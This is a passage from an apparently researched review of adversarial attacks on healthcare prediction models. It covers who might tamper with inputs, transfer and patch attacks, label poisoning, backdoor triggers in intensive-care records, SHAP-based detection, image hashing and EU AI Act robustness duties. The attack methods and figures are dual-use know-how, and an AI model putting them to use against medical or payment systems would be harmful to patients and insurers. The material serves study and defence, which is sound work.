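PGD, which could run only on the SVMs, had an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. It changed 97.8% of the census predictions but only 13% of the digit predictions. Under the √d rule, the digit predictions should have changed more, because a digit has 784 features and a census record has far fewer. But the census SVM had a Gaussian kernel and the digit SVM a polynomial one, so the kind of data was not the only difference. The attack could also produce invalid census records.

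Woldeyohannes also tested poisoning, an attack that adds crafted records to the training data. With a training set of 315, fifteen such records cut the census SVM's recall from 0.40 to 0.20, while its overall accuracy fell only from 80% to about 77%. Woldeyohannes could not repeat the test on a random forest because the library's poisoning attack worked only on SVMs.

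## What the choice of model changes for the security of a healthcare prediction

A fragile model becomes a security problem when someone can alter its inputs and has a reason to. In healthcare, the people who supply the inputs often have money at stake in the output, and they can alter the inputs without breaking into any system.

### Who could alter an input

Many US insurers pay according to the diagnosis and the procedure, so some providers record codes that bring in more than the patient's condition justifies, a practice known as upcoding. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, cite an estimate that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. They expect insurers to start asking for an algorithm's confirmation before they pay, and describe what could follow:

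- A dermatologist who earns a fee per operation could alter photographs of harmless moles so that the insurer's model approves surgery.
- A drug company could alter the scans that measure tumour size in a clinical trial.
- An insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic retinopathy could alter the mild cases so that they look healthy.

Submitting another patient's image is simpler than altering one, but easier to catch. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer can detect a substitute by comparing it with the patient's earlier images. An adversarial change leaves the identifying features in place. If the attacker alters only borderline cases, on which specialists disagree, an expert reviewing the image will probably not notice anything wrong.

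Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, add patients to the list of possible attackers. A patient might want a false negative to hide a stigmatized condition, or a false positive to move up a surgery waiting list, and telemedicine lets patients supply some of their own data. Clinicians usually can't see a model's internals, but they control its inputs and can read its outputs. Outside criminals can exploit the outdated systems that many hospitals still run, including medical image archives.

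Healthcare fraud is real, but Finlayson and colleagues call their attack scenarios hypothetical. Chang and colleagues mention a US fraud case with 193 defendants and $1.6 billion in losses, which is evidence of a motive but not of an attack on a model. All the attack results in this comparison come from researchers' experiments, which measure what an attacker could do but not how often attacks happen.

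Upcoding is the closest thing to an attack already in use. Finlayson and colleagues argue that it can count as an adversarial attack on a payment algorithm, because the provider looks for the combination of codes that pays most, and each code may be truthful on its own. Upcoding targets records, but of the healthcare security studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 41.1% dealt with diagnosis from images and 2% with predicting disease risk. Adversarial examples were the subject of 43.8% of the studies.

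### What an attacker needs from each model

A clinician who can only submit inputs and read the results can use the same kinds of attack on all three models, either searching by repeated queries or computing inputs on a substitute model. A forest's lack of a gradient is not an advantage here, because this attacker can't calculate a CNN's gradient either. The missing gradient matters more if the attacker has stolen the model, but that attacker can read the forest's thresholds and use the leaf search.

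A hospital can make query-based attacks harder whichever model it uses. These attacks often submit hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one input. A system that accepts one X-ray per order and keeps a log would make them slow and conspicuous.

The number of features also matters when the attacker can change only some of them, a case the earlier √d calculation left out. Suppose the attacker controls m of the d features in a linear model with equal weights of 1/√d. Moving each of those m features by ε shifts the score by mε/√d, so shifting the score by 1 requires ε = √d/m.

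If a model relies equally on 30 standardized fields, an attacker who controls all of them needs to shift each by 0.18 standard deviations to change the prediction. An attacker who controls only three needs to shift each by 1.8, which may be enough to look odd. But if the model relies equally on only three fields, an attacker who controls those three needs to shift each by just 0.58. A developer can therefore gain some security by relying more on fields that come straight from an instrument and less on those that a patient or a billing department fills in. This applies to both random forests and SVMs, although the numbers will differ.

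For a 224 by 224 image, an attacker who controls 1% of the pixels needs to change them by 0.45 on the 0-to-1 scale. Such a change is very visible but possible, which suggests why a small, conspicuous patch can have the same effect as an invisible change to the whole image.

Finlayson and colleagues tested an invisible attack and a patch attack on three CNNs, all 50-layer ResNets. The invisible attack was PGD with 20 steps and an L-infinity budget of 0.02. The patch was a single image fragment, computed to work on any picture in any position. As a control, they made an ordinary patch from the image that the network most confidently assigned to the target class. The table gives accuracy in percent.

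| | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |
| Crafted patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Crafted patch, transferred | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

The crafted patch did far more damage than the ordinary one, so the covered area alone doesn't explain the networks' errors. Since one patch works on every image, an attacker could attach it to the camera lens without altering any files. A radiologist would see the patch, but in a fully automatic system no one would be checking the images.

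The transferred attacks came from a second network with the same design as the target, which favours the attacker. The success rates could be much lower with a less similar substitute network.

### When an attack carries over to another model

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how much the similarity between substitute and target matters. Their attacker can't query the target and has to compute the altered images on a substitute. They used two CNN designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and varied the design, the training images, and whether the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.02 (the L-infinity limit) on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the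 target's AUC, averaged over the FGSM and PGD attacks.

| | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained substitute, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained substitute, other design | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target without pretraining, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Substitute without pretraining, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
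| The same, but trained on other images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Other design and other images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

On the retinal photographs, an attacker without any access to the pretrained target could completely reverse its ranking of the images. A target that was not pretrained, and that differed from the attacker's network in design and training images, kept an AUC of 0.66. Pretraining helped the attacker most on the retinal task, where it also improved clean performance most. On lymph node tissue, pretraining brought no benefit, and attacks transferred less well between pretrained networks than between networks without pretraining.

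Random changes of the same size also had almost no effect on the retinal network without pretraining. When the researchers shuffled the attack's pixel changes into random positions, the network's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.86 on clean images.

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers of security-critical systems to keep the architecture and training data confidential and to avoid standard components where they can, but only in addition to other defences and only if performance doesn't suffer much. Their own results show that giving up pretraining can reduce performance a lot. With about 3,900 retinal images for development, a pretrained network had an AUC of 0.88, which fell to 0.13 under an attack built using a similar substitute network. A network without pretraining fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but this was because it had learned too little to be useful in a clinic.

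Keeping the model's design secret also gives less protection against insiders. A clinician who can query the model can use its answers to train a better substitute without knowing the design.

All these networks are CNNs. There is much less evidence on transfer between model families, and none of the experiments in this comparison measures it among a CNN, an SVM and a random forest trained on the same clinical data. Han and Rubinstein tested transfer only from one Gaussian SVM to another. The closest evidence comes from Djilani and colleagues, who found that attacks on intensive-care records transferred from TabNet to the forest, but not from the forest to two of the neural networks.

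Attacks can therefore transfer well from one model to another but not at all in the reverse direction. Bortsova and colleagues think that attacks transfer when two models have similar decision boundaries. If so, choosing an unusual model family should make transfer harder, but only until the attacker guesses the family. A random forest is one of the first guesses anyone would make for patient records, and an attacker can train several substitute models and try them all.

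### Corrupted training data

No model family is safe from an attacker who can change the training data. *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems* (Imam, 2024) tested this on 5,110 patient records used to predict strokes. Imam changed the labels of 25 two-year-old patients from "no stroke" to "stroke" and retrained the models. The random forest's accuracy stayed at 0.88, while the SVM's fell from 0.76 to 0.74.

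The experiment can't support the forest's small apparent advantage, because Imam scored the models on the contaminated data. The number of strokes in the test set rose from 173 to 190. If the split stayed the same, 17 of the 25 false labels were in the test set, leaving only about eight to corrupt the training. Recall rose after the attack, from 0.24 to 0.27 for the forest and from 0.43 to 0.47 for the SVM, probably because predictions of stroke in two-year-olds were counted as correct.

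Accuracy is also a poor measure for these data. Only about 5% of the test patients had a stroke, so a model that never predicted one would have an accuracy of 0.95, higher than either model's.

Imam used several standard explanation methods to rank the features by their influence on the predictions, and the attack changed these rankings even where accuracy stayed the same. In one ranking, work type moved from near the bottom to second place, plausibly because two-year-olds don't have jobs. Comparing the rankings after each retraining takes little effort and might reveal tampering that an accuracy check would miss. Legitimate new data can also change the rankings, so a change is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

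The tumour-cell images give better evidence that forests tolerate bad labels, because disputed labels hurt the forest much less than the SVM. But those disputes were honest disagreements between observers, and an attacker could choose to change the labels that would harm a forest most.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a hidden pattern to some training records, so that the finished model works normally until the same pattern appears in a new record. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, tested this on the task of predicting death from the intensive-care records of 21,139 patients. With less than 5% of the data poisoned, the pattern produced the attacker's chosen prediction in 97% of cases on average. Performance on ordinary records hardly changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the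 backdoor.

The attack targeted logistic regression and two neural networks, but not a forest, an SVM or a CNN. It didn't require knowing which model the victim would train, and a linear SVM is much like logistic regression, so the SVM is probably vulnerable too. A forest's response is harder to predict because it depends on whether its splits isolate the pattern.

This problem is larger when hospitals train a model jointly. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own patients' data and shares only what its model has learned. In *Secure Yet Fragile*, Nussbaum (2026) reports simulated attacks on federated medical models that combine images with text. An attack on one participant could degrade the shared model for all of them, and existing defences helped only partly. Keeping patient data private doesn't protect the model, and it may make bad data harder to find because nobody can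 inspect all of it.

### Detecting altered inputs

A hospital might still detect an attack that its model can't resist. Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, built detectors for health records and chest X-rays. The detectors use SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. An attack that barely changes the input may still change which features the model relies on.

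One detector is a small neural network trained on the SHAP values of both genuine and attacked inputs. Another uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. The autoencoder is trained only on the SHAP values of genuine inputs, so it should reconstruct those of attacked inputs badly. An SVM then sets how large the reconstruction error must be for an input to count as suspicious. The table gives detection accuracy in percent, with kernel density, an older method, for comparison. The last column shows results on an attack that was not in the detector's training data.

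| | Intensive-care records | Hypertension records | X-rays, familiar attack | X-rays, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attacked examples | 77 | 81 | 99–100 | 46–58 |
| Autoencoder | 66 | 53 | 85–88 | 86–88 |
| Kernel density | 67 | 67 | 83–84 | 66–72 |

The autoencoder is the more useful detector for X-rays because it works equally well against an unseen attack. It does much worse on records, where its result of 53% is hardly better than guessing if half the test records were altered. The best results on records, 77% and 81%, come from the type of detector that failed on X-rays when the attack changed, and the researchers didn't test that type against a new attack on records. Watson and Al Moubayed attribute the difficulty with records partly to the attack, which changes few entries and so disturbs the SHAP values less.

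Even 88% accuracy is low for routine use. Suppose the detector is right 88% of the time on both altered and genuine X-rays, and that one X-ray in 1,000 is altered. Out of 100,000 X-rays, it would catch 88 of the 100 altered ones and raise 11,988 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A hospital could accept this for a few high-value decisions, such as those based on scans in a drug trial, but not for every patient.

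The researchers describe the method as suitable for any model, but they tested it only on two neural networks, one for records and one for images. They calculated SHAP values from gradients, so a random forest would need a different calculation. They leave to future work a test against an attacker who tries to alter the prediction while keeping the SHAP values unchanged. The attack on Cohen and Giryes's hybrid showed that this is the most important test.

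### A sturdier model or a better-protected data path

A hospital can protect data on their way to the model instead of hardening the model itself. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that each imaging device store a hash of every image it takes. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and changing a single pixel changes the code. Anyone can later recalculate the hash to check whether the image has changed. They also suggest having a third party run the model, so that neither the provider nor the insurer handles the image between the device and the model.

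A hash works equally well for a forest, an SVM or a CNN, doesn't reduce accuracy, and doesn't depend on predicting the attacker's method. But it can't reveal a patch on the lens, because the device records the patch as part of the picture. It protects a laboratory value on its way from the analyser, but not a diagnosis code that a clinician types in, so it wouldn't prevent upcoding. Hospital data paths are also far from secure. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers.

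The argument for a sturdier model is that some altered inputs will get through. Its price is accuracy for every patient who isn't attacked, and Finlayson and colleagues ask for this trade-off to be made explicit. The skin-lesion results of Neethunath and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Adversarial training cost ConvNeXt 5.46 percentage points of accuracy on clean images but added 61.06 points under attack. If a share p of the images is attacked, the two versions make equally many mistakes when

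5.46 × (1 − p) = 61.06 × p

which gives p = 8.2%. Unless attackers alter about one image in 12, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall.

Counting all mistakes equally favours the ordinary network, because attackers choose cases where a wrong answer benefits them. If a forced mistake counts ten times as much as an accidental one, the break-even share of attacked images falls to about 0.9%. That would still be a high rate of attack for a hospital reading its own scans, but it may not be for an insurer whose model decides on payments, because the people sending the images gain from fooling it.

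This calculation compares two versions of one CNN. It is often unknown which family of models is more robust, because the rankings changed from one data set to another, so it would be a mistake to accept lower accuracy because of a family's reputation. Hospitals should usually protect the data path first, then use robustness to choose between models that are about equally accurate on their own data.

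One good reason to prefer a forest or a linear SVM for patient records is that a developer can often calculate exactly how much a record can change before the prediction does. For a CNN on images, the developer usually has only the results of the attacks tried so far. Knowing the limit shows which patients' predictions need a second look, though it doesn't make the model more robust.

### What European law requires

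The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to be robust. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes Article 15 as requiring these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Systems that keep learning after release must also be designed to limit the risk that their biased outputs feed back into their training.

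The duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules by a year, to 2 August 2028, for devices that need an independent assessment under EU device law, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). Even then, some of the AI Act's requirements may not apply in full where device law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

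Article 15 sets no metrics, thresholds or preferred type of model. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which measure of performance must stay stable, and against which changes. With a random forest for sepsis, that might be sensitivity when every laboratory value varies within its assay error. With a CNN that approves payments, it might be accuracy under an adaptive attack of one brightness level. These claims need different tests, and passing one test is not evidence for the other claim.

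Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in 2025, the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was a general overview of methods for neural networks, and a planned extension also covered only neural networks. Developers of forests or SVMs would have the same legal duty as developers of CNNs, but even less guidance on how to show that their models meet it.
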